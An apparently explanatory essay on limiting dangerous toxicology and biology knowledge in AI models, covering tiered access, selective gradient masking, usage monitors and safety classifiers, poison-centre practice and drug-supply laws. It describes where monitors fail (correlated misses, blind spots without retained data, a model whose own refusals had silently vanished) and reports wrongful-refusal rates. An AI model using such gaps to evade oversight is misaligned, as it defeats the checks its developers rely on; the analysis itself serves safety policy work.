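GPT-Rosalind gives verified scientists some extra knowledge and fewer refusals. Everyone else uses a public model that has much of the same knowledge but is trained to refuse requests for it, and a monitor checks its answers. The access tier helps legitimate scientists avoid wrongful refusals, but it does less to keep attackers from getting help, because they can try the public model instead.

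### Two models from one training run

An access tier would protect more if the public version lacked the restricted knowledge. A developer could train one model on everything and another on filtered data, but that means paying for two training runs. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get both models from one run. The method confines knowledge of a chosen subject to a small part of the model during training, and the developer can delete that part afterwards. Approved users get the complete model and everyone else gets the version without that part.

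The idea comes from gradient routing, a method Cloud and others introduced in 2024. When a model trains on a text, the training software calculates how to change each parameter so that the model would predict that text slightly better. These proposed changes make up the gradient. Normally the software applies all of them, so knowledge of any subject spreads throughout the model. Gradient routing controls which parameters each text can change.

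Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. Before training, they divide the parameters into a large retain part and a small forget part, and sort the training text into three groups. For text that a classifier has labelled as belonging to the forget domain, the software computes the whole gradient and then sets the retain part of it to zero:

change to retain parameters = 0

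change to forget parameters = −(learning rate) × (their gradient)

Suppose a model has only two parameters, one in the retain part and one in the forget part. A sentence about biology produces a gradient of 2 for the retain parameter and 3 for the forget parameter. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training would lower them by 0.2 and 0.3. Selective gradient masking leaves the retain parameter unchanged and lowers the forget parameter by 0.3, so the model can store the biology from that sentence only in the forget part.

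For text that is clearly about something else, the software switches the forget part off while the model processes it, so the model learns to work without that part. Text that the classifier can't place confidently goes through ordinary training and may change any parameter. After training, the developer sets every forget parameter to zero.

The older version of gradient routing blocks the training signal as it passes back through the model's activations. This also disturbs what other parameters learn and lets some restricted knowledge leak into the retain part. In a direct comparison, Shilov and colleagues found that their version removed more of the restricted knowledge and did less damage to the model's other knowledge.

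They made that comparison by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They knew the language of every story, so they could deliberately mislabel some to test the effect. In one test they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the forget part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, so in effect less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the retain part.

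A data filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The masked model does better because its forget part has already learned Spanish from the labelled stories. The model tends to use that part to process unlabelled Spanish stories too, so training on them mostly strengthens the same part. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly each kind of text changed each part. Spanish text mainly changed the forget part, but both languages changed the retain part by similar amounts, so the size of the changes doesn't fully explain the result. Leakage also fell as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

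Their other experiment is more relevant to specialist models. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, the forget part had only one of the 32 attention heads, which let the model relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process the result.

The masked model was compared with two filtered models, one trained without the biology articles and the other without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. At the same prediction error on other subjects, the masked model had a higher error on biology than either filtered model, so it had lost more biology for the same general ability. It needed about 5% to 6% more computing power than an ordinarily trained model to reach the same general ability. Restoring its biology knowledge took about seven times as much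 retraining as after unlearning with RMU, and about as much as after the stricter filter.

Masking removed some neighbouring knowledge, which matters to anyone who wants to give the reduced model to the public. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science combined, the masked model did worse than the model with only the biology articles filtered out, but better than the one with all four subjects filtered out.

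A 5% or 6% increase in compute is much less than training a second model would take. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that material can be more useful during the main training than afterwards, so the complete version may also be better at the restricted subject than a filtered model trained on it later. They suggest that medical researchers and people working on biological defence could have the complete version. This is still a proposal for future work, supported by some early findings. Their models were far too small for tests of dangerous abilities, and a higher prediction error doesn't prove that a model can no longer do something harmful.

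Wybitul imagines extending the idea to one model with a separate module for each restricted category. When a question activated the virology module, the system would check the user's credentials and block the answer if they were missing. Someone who kept the module switched off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge inside it. Wybitul describes this design as entirely theoretical. It would be more flexible than a choice between a complete and a reduced model, since a hospital could open the toxicology module to its pharmacists and keep virology closed.

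Selective gradient masking would also let developers who want to release open-weight models offer tiered access. They could publish the reduced model for anyone to download and keep the complete one on their own servers for verified users. The downloaded model would have no hidden expert part that someone could switch back on, although a user could still include the missing information in a question.

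The paracetamol treatment line still belongs in both the forget and retain domains, so the developer has to decide whether to delete it from the public model. That decision affects what the parent can learn, but the nurse can have the complete model either way.

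## The case for answering and monitoring use

Anyone in the United States can phone a poison centre and talk to a pharmacist or nurse. A parent who calls will be asked about the child but won't have to prove anything. Supporters of usage monitoring think medical models should work in much the same way. The model would answer nearly everyone, and the developer would look for signs of misuse and act on them.

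Most people who ask about poisons have an innocent reason. The poison centre in Berlin handles about 45,000 human cases a year, and about half of the enquiries come from the public. Thal and Reinhold (2022) report in *Advice for lay callers with low-risk poison exposures* that about 78% of the public's enquiries concern children aged 12 or under, and that in roughly 90% of cases staff can recommend watching the patient at home. Helpline callers aren't a fair sample of chatbot users, and a poisoner has little reason to ring a helpline. Still, poisoners probably make up no more than a tiny share of a chatbot's users.

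Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask a question wants to hurt someone. A model that refuses them all wrongly refuses 9,999 people to avoid helping one, and if the question is about a household medicine, that one person can find the answer in a textbook. Refusing everyone is easier to justify if that person could kill thousands. This is why OpenAI, which answers most questions on its public models and monitors their use, still blocks the most dangerous biological requests from everyone.

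Supporters also argue that a conversation reveals more about someone's purpose than a single question does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of its models using simulated conversations about self-harm and violence, in which usually no single message reveals the user's purpose, but the conversation as a whole can. A licence check takes place before the first question, so it can't use this evidence.

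### A poison centre call, step by step

If the parent who found the toddler next to an open bottle phones the Maryland Poison Center, the specialist first asks about the child's age, weight, health conditions and regular medicines, according to the center's *What To Expect When You Call*. The specialist then asks what the child took, how much, how long ago, and what symptoms the child has.

According to Maryland Poison Center's *Why So Many Questions?*, staff may need the patient's weight for a calculation, and they need the product's exact name because two kitchen cleaners can have quite different ingredients. They also ask whether the product was in its original container and within a child's reach. Some callers find these questions frustrating because they only want a quick answer. HRSA's *Calling Poison Help*, the US government's guide for callers, advises parents to be ready to say where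 they are and how long it would take to get to a hospital.

The specialist may put the parent on hold to do the calculation or check a reference before recommending what to do. About 65% of Maryland's cases can stay at home. If the child needs to go to hospital, the specialist phones ahead with advice on treatment and follows the case until the child goes home. If the child stays at home, the specialist may ring later to check for symptoms. How often they ring depends on the poison and the patient's health.

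Together, these questions probably make the service awkward for a poisoner to use, though none is meant to catch one. Someone who only wants to know how much of a drug is dangerous would have to invent a patient's weight, symptoms and time of poisoning, and then deal with a follow-up call.

The parent also gets a decision about one child, not a general rule. The specialist uses the toxic threshold to make that decision but doesn't need to mention it. A medical model could also do this by asking about the child and then telling the parent to go to hospital or ring a poison centre. The parent would get most of the threshold's protection without learning the number. Removing the knowledge would lose this advantage, because the model would have nothing to base its advice on. This approach doesn't help the nurse, who needs the number, and neither a model nor a poison centre can be sure that the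 child exists.

Cincinnati Children's *Drug and Poison Information Center* describes a medical chart for each call, which staff update until the symptoms are over. They share the patient's name only if they refer the patient to hospital, and only with the health staff involved. In Maryland, callers can withhold their name and number, although the poison centre can't ring back without a number.

Poison centres can also search these records for patterns. Wan, McIntyre and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Real-Time Surveillance of Illnesses Related to Shellfish Consumption in British Columbia*, describe software that scans the previous 24 hours of cases every hour and flags human poisonings in the province whose notes contain words such as "oyster" or "mussel". Food safety specialists read the flagged cases and decide whether to refer each one to a regional health authority.

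The software raised 79 alerts in two years, and the specialists referred 46 of them. Some of the others were about allergies, and at least one was about oyster mushrooms. The software also missed 11 cases, mostly because of errors after a code update. The system looks for outbreaks rather than murderers, but AI developers similarly have software check everything and a person read a small part of it.

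### When a caller may intend harm

Poison centres also hear from people who have taken an overdose on purpose or are thinking about it. The Georgia Poison Center developed a protocol for these calls with the state's emergency services and the state branch of 988, the American suicide and crisis line. *Managing Mental Health Crisis Calls Received by a US Poison Center* (2025) reports that the centre managed 533 mental health crisis cases in 2024 and transferred 45 of them, or 8.4%, to 911. Staff could usually keep working with callers without calling out an ambulance or the police, though the transfer rate doesn't measure how the callers fared.

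988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires each centre to have a written policy on what counsellors do. At one centre, Mental Health Minnesota, counsellors assess anyone who indicates a risk of suicide. Under its *988 Policies and Procedures*, they consider the person's desire to die, intent, capability, and the "buffers" that might hold them back. The counsellor then tries to help the caller make a safety plan before bringing in anyone else.

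988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016) calls this approach active engagement. Counsellors talk openly with callers about their suicidal thoughts and work with them on staying safe. They send emergency services against a caller's wishes only as a last resort, and 988 Lifeline (2024) now requires centres to look for local alternatives before calling 911.

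A chatbot that keeps talking to someone who asks about an overdose, rather than just refusing, can ask whether they have already taken something, explain that treatment works best early, and give them a number to ring. But a chatbot is not a trained counsellor, and talking only helps if the model does it well. OpenAI worked on this with more than 170 mental health experts in 2025, and reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that responses falling short of its own standard had dropped by 65% to 80%.

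Even trained staff can miss a caller's intent. Crisis line workers often depend on callers to say they are suicidal, and people in the most danger may struggle to put their feelings into words, according to *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk*. *Poisonings with Suicidal Intent Aged 0–21 Years Reported to Poison Centers 2003–12* explains that Florida's poison centres record a suspected suicide attempt based on the caller's report rather than the specialist's judgement. Context therefore probably reveals less about intent than supporters of monitoring hope, though still more than a refusal would.

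If a caller seems to want to poison someone else, staff can't rely on the caller to keep the victim safe. American medical privacy law, which protects Maryland's poison records, allows health staff to warn the police or the intended victim about a serious and imminent threat. An odd question about a drug would rarely be enough alone to justify a warning, so staff have to keep the caller talking and judge whether the threat is real.

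### Harold Shipman

Licensing does not protect people when the licensed person is the murderer. Harold Shipman was a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester. In 1976 a court convicted him of forging prescriptions to get an opioid for his own use, but the General Medical Council, which registers British doctors, let him keep practising. In January 2000 a jury found him guilty of murdering 15 patients. A public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith later concluded that he had killed about 250 between 1971 and 1998, mostly with opioids he obtained through prescriptions.

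Any access tier would have given Shipman access, because he was a registered doctor with an ordinary reason to ask about strong painkillers. He had learned their effects at medical school. His records were more revealing, because they showed how much of one drug he was obtaining and how many of his patients were dying, but nobody routinely checked either figure. In March 1998 a doctor from a neighbouring practice told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated, found nothing and closed the case, and Shipman killed three more people before they arrested him that September.

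The inquiry's fourth report, in 2004, was about controlled drugs, and Parliament changed the law in the Health Act 2006. Hospitals and other large healthcare organisations must now appoint an accountable officer, who monitors how staff use and prescribe these drugs and looks into concerns. Health bodies, regulators and the police share information through local networks. Doctors who prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs privately must use a standard form with their own identifying number on it, so officials can see how much each doctor prescribes.

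These reforms are good evidence for monitoring people who already have a licence, but weaker evidence for monitoring what people ask a chatbot. The officers look at prescriptions and stocks, which show that someone has obtained a drug, whereas a question shows only curiosity. Shipman wouldn't have needed to ask a chatbot anything. Prescription monitoring also has a problem with false alarms.

### Classifiers on questions and answers

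OpenAI describes its monitoring of public models in most detail in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the later card for GPT-6 Astra. A fast classifier checks every conversation only for whether it touches on biology and chemistry or on computer security. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The system blocks some help with legitimate but risky laboratory work, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus.

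For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers that RMU scrambles. If the classifiers detect signs that the model is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the output while a separate check decides whether to block the rest or let it continue.

OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 monitor on a set of difficult biology cases. The monitor caught 87.7% of them from the user's prompt, 89.7% from the model's answer and 94.8% overall, presumably because either check can flag a case. If the two checks erred independently, both would miss only about 1.3% of cases (12.3% of 10.3%). They both missed 5.2%, so the answer to a harmless-looking request probably often looks harmless too.

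Those figures don't show how many innocent questions the monitor stops, but other tests in the Astra card give some idea of the trade-off. OpenAI tested the models without the monitor, while SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested them with safeguards on.

| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to severe-risk requests (OpenAI) | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Safe responses to dual-use requests (OpenAI) | 91.1% | 97.0% |
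| Harmless requests the model did not refuse (OpenAI) | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Refusals of requests that called for refusal (SecureBio) | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests the system allowed (SecureBio) | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra is clearly safer, but it also refuses more harmless biology requests. In SecureBio's test, wrongful refusals rose from about 1% to nearly 5%. That may be acceptable on a general chatbot, where few people ask about dangerous biology, but it would be a daily nuisance on a toxicology model. The fast classifier would also be of little use there, because nearly every question would be on a sensitive topic and the slower model would have to check it.

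Testing only the whole system can mislead a developer that uses several layers of safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) describes an early version of the model whose own trained refusals had almost disappeared on one task. Versions with the full safeguards still refused every request, so testing those alone would have missed the fault. OpenAI fixed it after SecureBio reported it. Each layer therefore needs its own test, especially if the developer switches one off for trusted customers.

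### Reviewing accounts

Monitoring doesn't have to catch every dangerous request if the attacker needs to make many. OpenAI's plan for biological threats assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over several steps, so the company worries less about the model giving one harmful answer. If the monitor missed 5% of dangerous requests at random, the chance of it missing five in a row would be about one in three million. The real chance must be much higher, because whatever hides one request is likely to hide similar ones. But a long project still gives the developer more opportunities to notice the attacker.

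A poisoner needs only one answer to learn when paracetamol becomes toxic, and the question looks like one a nurse would ask. Account review is therefore weak when the same fact protects and harms, although a single answer can also do the least damage in those cases. It is strong against someone trying to make a biological weapon, who would need many answers.

When an account passes a certain level of risk, OpenAI's software examines it more closely, and sometimes a person does too. They check for signs of malicious intent, repeated attempts to get practical help with something forbidden, and increasingly dangerous requests. Like the crisis lines, OpenAI has milder options to try before the most drastic one, which is banning the account. It can monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do, or suggest that the user apply for trusted access. OpenAI has also trained Astra to follow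 stricter rules for high-risk users, holding back on a wider range of dual-use questions.

A hospital might give hundreds of staff access to a model through a single account. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier to each person's requests, so it can act against one nurse without cutting off the whole hospital. But OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that this enforcement will flag some valuable work.

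OpenAI has a system called safety context, which combines warning signs of self-harm or violence from separate conversations. Someone might describe a hopeless week on Monday and ask about tablets on Thursday. A monitor might not flag either conversation alone, but it should flag the two together.

### Safe completions

Monitoring doesn't settle what the model should say to someone it isn't sure about. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes the company's approach, safe completion, which it introduced across its models with GPT-5. The model gives the protective part of an answer and withholds details that would help someone carry out harm. In training, OpenAI penalises answers that break its safety rules, with heavier penalties for worse breaches, and rewards the other answers according to how helpful they are. A refusal can earn some of that reward by pointing the user to something useful.

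A good safe completion would tell the parent to ring the poison centre now, without waiting for symptoms, and to have the bottle and the child's weight ready. If someone seems to be in crisis, the model should ask directly whether they have taken anything and give them the emergency and crisis numbers. Neither reply has to include a toxic threshold, and both are more useful than a refusal. The nurse still needs the treatment line, so the model would have to infer from the blood result and the time since the overdose that the nurse is probably treating someone.

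OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer legitimate ones across its general tests, though it is slightly more cautious on harmless biology. A better model can therefore sometimes reduce both unsafe answers and needless refusals, by recognising more accurately what a conversation is about.

### What monitoring requires

Poison centres can rely on judgement because a trained person handles every call. The centre in New South Wales manages nearly 120,000 calls a year with about 30 specialists and 30 doctors, many of them part-time or casual, according to *Tele-triaging*. In Berlin, Thal and Reinhold put the full cost of advising one member of the public at €36.19. A company with millions of users can't have a pharmacist in every conversation, so software has to choose which conversations people review. Those reviewers need to know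 the subject, because someone without medical training could easily mistake a night nurse's series of questions about overdoses for a plan to harm someone.

The developer also has to keep records long enough to see a pattern, and many customers don't want it to. Hospitals are especially reluctant to leave patients' details on another company's servers. OpenAI has promised some customers that it won't retain their data. It also says that its separate monitor for models that exceed their instructions can't piece together a whole task when requests arrive without a lasting identifier. Misuse spread over several weeks would presumably be hard to spot for similar reasons. A hospital could do the monitoring itself, since it already logs who opens which patient's file, but a small pharmacy probably couldn't.

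Privacy matters to members of the public too. A caller to the Maryland centre can stay anonymous, and medical privacy law covers the record of the call. A chatbot account is usually tied to a name or email address, and that law doesn't normally apply to the company behind a consumer chatbot. If people in crisis believe that a stranger may read their messages or send the police, some won't ask, even though monitoring is meant to help them.

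Finally, the model has to run on a computer that someone responsible controls. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can monitor its own staff, but nobody monitors a copy on a private laptop.

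## The case for leaving knowledge open and controlling the substances

Someone who learns a drug's toxic threshold from a model on a private laptop still has to get hold of the drug. Pharmacy regulators have relied on this for decades. They make manufacturers publish what a medicine does in overdose, and they restrict who can buy it and how much. Under the same policy for AI, specialist models would answer questions about toxicity, and suppliers of drugs, chemicals and biological materials would be responsible for preventing harm.

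### What drug makers have to publish

In the United States, the federal regulation 21 CFR 201.57 sets out what a prescription drug's prescribing information, the technical document written for health professionals, must contain. One of its sections is headed "Overdosage". *Overdosage Information in Prescription Drug Labeling* (Brodsky, 2024), a presentation by an FDA labelling official, lists what manufacturers must include there. They must describe the symptoms and complications of an overdose, the concentrations in body fluids associated with toxicity, and anything that affects how the body eliminates the drug. They must also state how much of the drug in a single dose usually causes symptoms and how much is likely to threaten life. The section then covers treatment, including any proven antidote and whether dialysis removes the drug.

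American law requires drug manufacturers to publish facts that can both protect and harm. The prescribing information must list the toxic amount and the treatment for an overdose in the same section, because it has to give health professionals what they need to use the drug safely.

Nobody needs a licence to read a prescription drug's approved labelling. The company has to submit the text electronically within 14 days, and public websites such as DailyMed then post it. When the FDA analysed a set of these labels, 77% had an Overdosage section. The regulation covers only prescription drugs, so it applies to tablets that combine paracetamol with an opioid but not to ordinary paracetamol from a supermarket.

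Anyone can read a drug's technical label, but the FDA and the company must agree on its wording before approval, and the company can't recommend a treatment in it without supporting data. For some drugs the FDA also approves a simpler guide for patients, which may tell them what to do after an overdose.

### Four ways to restrict supply

The US government sorts drugs that people might abuse into five schedules by risk, and doctors can't prescribe those in the strictest one at all. The rules on storage, records and repeat supplies tighten as the risk rises. If a drug requires a prescription, a clinician has to decide whether the patient needs it and how much to prescribe. Pharmacist-only drugs don't require a prescription, but the buyer has to go through a pharmacist, who can ask questions and refuse the sale. Regulators place a few drugs in restricted programmes with further conditions, and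 officials can monitor prescriptions for unusual patterns.

Pack-size limits don't depend on anyone judging the buyer. They reduce how much people take home from one purchase, and so how much is in the bathroom cabinet months later.

Australia has recently used several of these controls on painkillers. In 2018 it made codeine available only on prescription. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospitals then treated fewer poisonings with tablets that combine codeine and paracetamol. In February 2025 the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medicines regulator, cut the largest paracetamol pack in supermarkets by a fifth and halved the largest pack that a pharmacy can sell without a pharmacist's supervision. About 50 Australians a year were dying of paracetamol overdoses, and rates of intentional overdose were highest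 among adolescents and young adults.

Researchers don't yet seem to have published any results on deaths or hospital admissions since the 2025 change. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, from May 2026, says the new limits are too recent to evaluate fully. It supports smaller packs as a way to limit impulsive overdoses but says they probably won't prevent repeat poisonings, for which it recommends better care after an overdose.

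### Britain's smaller packs

Britain has much longer experience, because its government restricted paracetamol pack sizes in September 1998. Earlier interviews with hospital patients had shown that many overdoses were impulsive and involved tablets already in the house, so smaller packs would leave fewer tablets within reach.

Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, report what happened over the next 11 years. They counted deaths from paracetamol alone, with or without alcohol, in England and Wales in each quarter from 1993 to 2009. They included people aged 10 or over whose deaths the coroner had recorded as suicide or as of undetermined intent. A randomised trial was impossible because the law applied to everyone at once, so they used an interrupted time-series analysis, which compares events after a change with what the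 earlier trend would have predicted. In its basic form, the model is a straight line with a break in it:

deaths per quarter = a + b × t + c × L + d × s

Here t is the number of quarters since the data began, L is 0 before the law and 1 after it, and s is the number of quarters since the law (0 before it). The old trend is a + b × t. A negative c means deaths dropped suddenly when the law took effect, and a negative d means they then fell faster, or rose more slowly, than before.

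On average, 17 fewer people died each quarter than expected from the earlier trend (95% confidence interval 9 to 25), a reduction of about 43%. Over 45 quarters, that comes to 765 fewer deaths. For this estimate, the researchers assumed that deaths would have kept rising without the law. When they assumed no further rise, the reduction was 36%.

Registrations for liver transplants after paracetamol poisoning fell by 61% relative to the earlier trend. That result is less certain, because the more cautious calculation gave a smaller fall that was not statistically significant. The number of transplants performed did not fall significantly either.

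People did not take fewer overdoses after the law. The Oxford hospital the researchers monitored recorded about 567 non-fatal paracetamol overdoses per year before the law and 602 per year after it. If the law saved lives, it was probably by making overdoses smaller. Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (2004), in *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, had already found 20% fewer large paracetamol overdoses in the second and third years after the law.

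### Did the law cause the fall?

Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, also found that paracetamol deaths had fallen, from 8.8 per million people in 1997 to 5.3 in 2004, but they doubted that the law on packs was the cause. They divided the yearly death rates for other drugs by the rate for paracetamol. If the law had reduced paracetamol deaths in particular, those ratios should have risen after 1998, but the ratios for aspirin and antidepressants did not change significantly. Perhaps fewer people were dying from drug overdoses in general, for reasons unrelated to packs.

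Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that these were poor comparisons. The 1998 law also restricted aspirin packs, so a fall in aspirin deaths could count in its favour. Doctors were also moving patients to newer antidepressants that are less toxic in overdose. Morgan and colleagues found no matching drop around 1998 in suicides that did not involve drugs, so a general fall in suicide can't be the whole explanation.

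The 2013 study, which Gunnell also worked on, had five more years of data and adjusted for deaths from other drugs. Those deaths fell by 25%, but without a sudden drop in 1998, and adjusting for them barely changed the estimate for paracetamol. However, the sudden drop in paracetamol deaths disappeared when the researchers moved the start date back nine months, to when manufacturers began to change their packaging. Studies in Scotland found no effect on deaths, and Scottish hospitals still admit about 5,800 people a year with paracetamol poisoning, according to *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*.

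The law probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than 765. Buckley and Gunnell thought the effect was real but much more modest than hoped, and suspected weak enforcement. Tighter limits don't always help more. Ireland had smaller pack limits than Britain, yet Gunnell and colleagues found that overdoses in Ireland and England were about the same size.

Steeg and colleagues examined 20 reviews of attempts to prevent suicide by restricting access to the means. In five of the six studies that measured hospital admissions after Britain's paracetamol law, admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31%, but the evidence on deaths was mixed. The results for pesticides are stronger. In the better studies, national bans on highly hazardous pesticides reduced overall suicide rates by 7% to 45%, and bans worked better than licensing. But a pesticide ban is practical only if farmers can switch to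 something less toxic. A ban would not suit paracetamol, which hospitals and households still need.

### Who the limits stop

Gunnell and colleagues also report interviews with 60 patients in Oxford who had taken larger paracetamol overdoses. Half had taken the overdose within an hour of first thinking about it. Limiting what is in the house can help such people even though nobody knows they are at risk.

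Still, 52 of the 58 who answered the question said they would have taken an overdose even if packs had been smaller. This is consistent with the figures on deaths, since someone can still take an overdose but survive because there was less in the cupboard.

Supply limits are less effective against people who plan. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* (Brand, Bale and colleagues, 2024) studied 127 patients and found that 77% had used only paracetamol that was already at home. Those who had bought some for the purpose scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent, and 71% of them needed the antidote, compared with 43% of the others. Supply limits are also weak against insiders such as Harold Shipman, who could lawfully prescribe the drugs he used to kill.

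### When health authorities ask for silence

Health authorities treat some publication as potentially harmful. The World Health Organization (WHO) asks journalists who report a suicide not to describe the method explicitly or give details of the place. WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023) explains that widely publicised suicides are often followed by more, while stories of people who came through a crisis can lead to fewer.

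The effect seems to be stronger when reports name the method. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* cites a meta-analysis of 31 studies that compared suicide rates before and after media coverage. The risk of suicide rose by 13% after extensive reporting. When reports named the method, the risk of suicide by that method rose by 30%. These comparisons can't rule out every other cause, but the larger rise for the same method is hard to explain as coincidence.

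It can be right to publish toxic amounts on DailyMed and wrong to print them in a newspaper, mostly because of who reads them and in what state of mind. A doctor opens DailyMed's prescribing information to look up an overdose, whereas a newspaper shows a method to thousands of people who weren't looking for one, a few of whom may be in crisis.

The Oxford interviews suggest that the distinction is weaker online. Eight of the 60 patients had used the internet to look up suicide methods, and five of them said that what they read had influenced their choice and told them about toxic amounts. But ignorance also did harm. Forty-two patients had expected to lose consciousness, which does not usually happen, and 23 of them said they would not have taken paracetamol had they known this and that the effects would not be immediate. Gunnell and colleagues see a case for telling the public, although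 they warn that publicity could have the opposite effect.

When a nurse asks a medical chatbot about a blood result, the answer serves the same purpose as the Overdosage section of a drug's prescribing information. But if the chatbot brings up methods and amounts with someone in despair who is talking about their week, it does what WHO asks journalists not to do. Developers who leave the knowledge open would therefore still need something like safe completion for people who seem to be in crisis.

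### Controls outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar division between knowledge and supply. They think that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they argue that a model usually lacks the information that would show whether a request is harmful. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harmful part is the linked web page, which the model isn't shown. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

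Supporters of this approach would put the defences where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means the scanners and lists of blocked websites that email companies already run, which work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message. Pack-size limits also apply whether someone learned about a drug from a chatbot, a textbook or a relative, even if the chatbot is an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

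Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons. Much of the information is already public, they write, and the hard part is the physical work, from getting materials to handling them safely. Most questions an attacker would ask are about ordinary biology, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

They also want developers to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine or an older model. The added risk is probably small for a toxic threshold that the law already requires a manufacturer to publish.

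Their position is less absolute than their title suggests. They accept that models should refuse to produce material that is harmful whatever the user does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also see a safety advantage in keeping models on a developer's servers, where staff can monitor use. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of their points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model and that developers have to work out which ones case by case.

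### Help is more than facts

The most serious objection to relying on downstream controls is that a model does more than state facts. The Overdosage section is the same for every reader and can't answer follow-up questions, whereas a model can explain why an experiment failed, suggest the next step and adapt its advice to the equipment someone has. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that AI could help with the practical stages of making a weapon, but they wrote in early 2024, when models were much weaker. GPT-Rosalind's results on practical laboratory work suggest that the difficulty of hands-on work is less of a barrier than it used to be.

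Tailored help can also weaken supply controls. A drug label doesn't help anyone get the drug, but a model that answered every question might help a user evade the restrictions on buying it. A developer who wants to rely on pharmacists to control access would at least have to stop the model from giving that help. This is easier than withholding toxicology, because a nurse treating an overdose doesn't need to know how to evade those restrictions.

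Many substances that can injure people are ordinary household or garden products, which shops sell to anyone without a pharmacist's involvement. Regulators could restrict more of them, but this would place some burden on everyone who uses them properly.

Controls on biological materials still have gaps. In November 2025, 20 experts in fields including molecular biology, AI and ethics met to discuss the risks of models that design DNA and proteins. Their recommendations, which idw's *AI in Medicine and Biology* (2026) summarises, include identity checks, better tracking of critical synthesis equipment and more binding rules for providers, which suggests that existing controls are not enough. The experts also recommend safeguards at every stage from the training data to the finished biological product, including tiered access to sensitive data on pathogens, rather than relying on supply controls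 alone. They warn against blanket restrictions on research.

### How far an answer resembles a drug

The comparison with pharmacy works best for facts that pharmacy regulators already publish. A poisoner who learns the toxic dose of paracetamol from a model still faces the same purchase limits.

It works less well as an argument about answers in general. A shop can reduce the harm of an overdose by selling half as many tablets, but half an answer is sometimes useless and sometimes all that an expert needs. A person can also copy an answer and pass it on repeatedly, whereas a tablet can be swallowed only once. Biological agents are more like information in this respect because some of them reproduce, so limiting their quantity offers much less protection than it does for a painkiller.

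Drug companies and AI developers also have different incentives. A drug company must publish accurate toxicity information and sell its product in packs that comply with the law. If an AI developer leaves prevention to others, shops, laboratories and email companies bear most of the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to share that cost, but see no legal way to make them.

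Finally, regulators can correct a supply limit that turns out to be too loose. Britain had years of death records to learn from, and Australia tightened its rules after seeing how many people were still being hurt. But with an agent that could start a pandemic, regulators might not learn that the controls were too weak until a pandemic had begun.

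## Can harmful knowledge be removed without the protective knowledge?

Supply controls protect least against someone who could start a pandemic, so developers still have good reason to remove some knowledge from models. Rathi and Radford showed that a developer can remove medical knowledge as a whole. A hospital needs a more selective method that removes what a poisoner would use but keeps what a nurse needs.

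A developer can't remove the harmful use of the paracetamol treatment line from a model and keep the protective one. The line separates blood levels that need the antidote from levels that don't, and it also marks roughly where liver damage begins. Any model that can tell a nurse whether to treat a patient must contain that boundary, so it also contains the information a poisoner would want.

The developer could train the model to give only a decision and never the threshold behind it, as a poison centre can. That may be sensible, but it doesn't remove the capability, because the model still contains the threshold. Someone could work it out from the model's correct decisions about many different patients.

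The argument applies only where protection depends on the exact fact, and some good advice does not. A model can tell every parent to ring a poison centre without knowing when paracetamol becomes toxic. It could also learn the British rule of treating every patient who took the drug in stages. A model could still give cautious advice like this after the exact fact was removed, but such rules mean treating more people, as happened in Britain after 2012. A hospital that stopped using the treatment line would have to treat nearly everyone.

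### Facts a model can work out again

Deleting a single fact may not be enough, because a model can sometimes deduce it from others. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning deep if nobody can use a given set of rules to deduce the deleted fact from the facts the model still has. Unlearning is superficial if the model has lost the fact itself but kept others that imply it.

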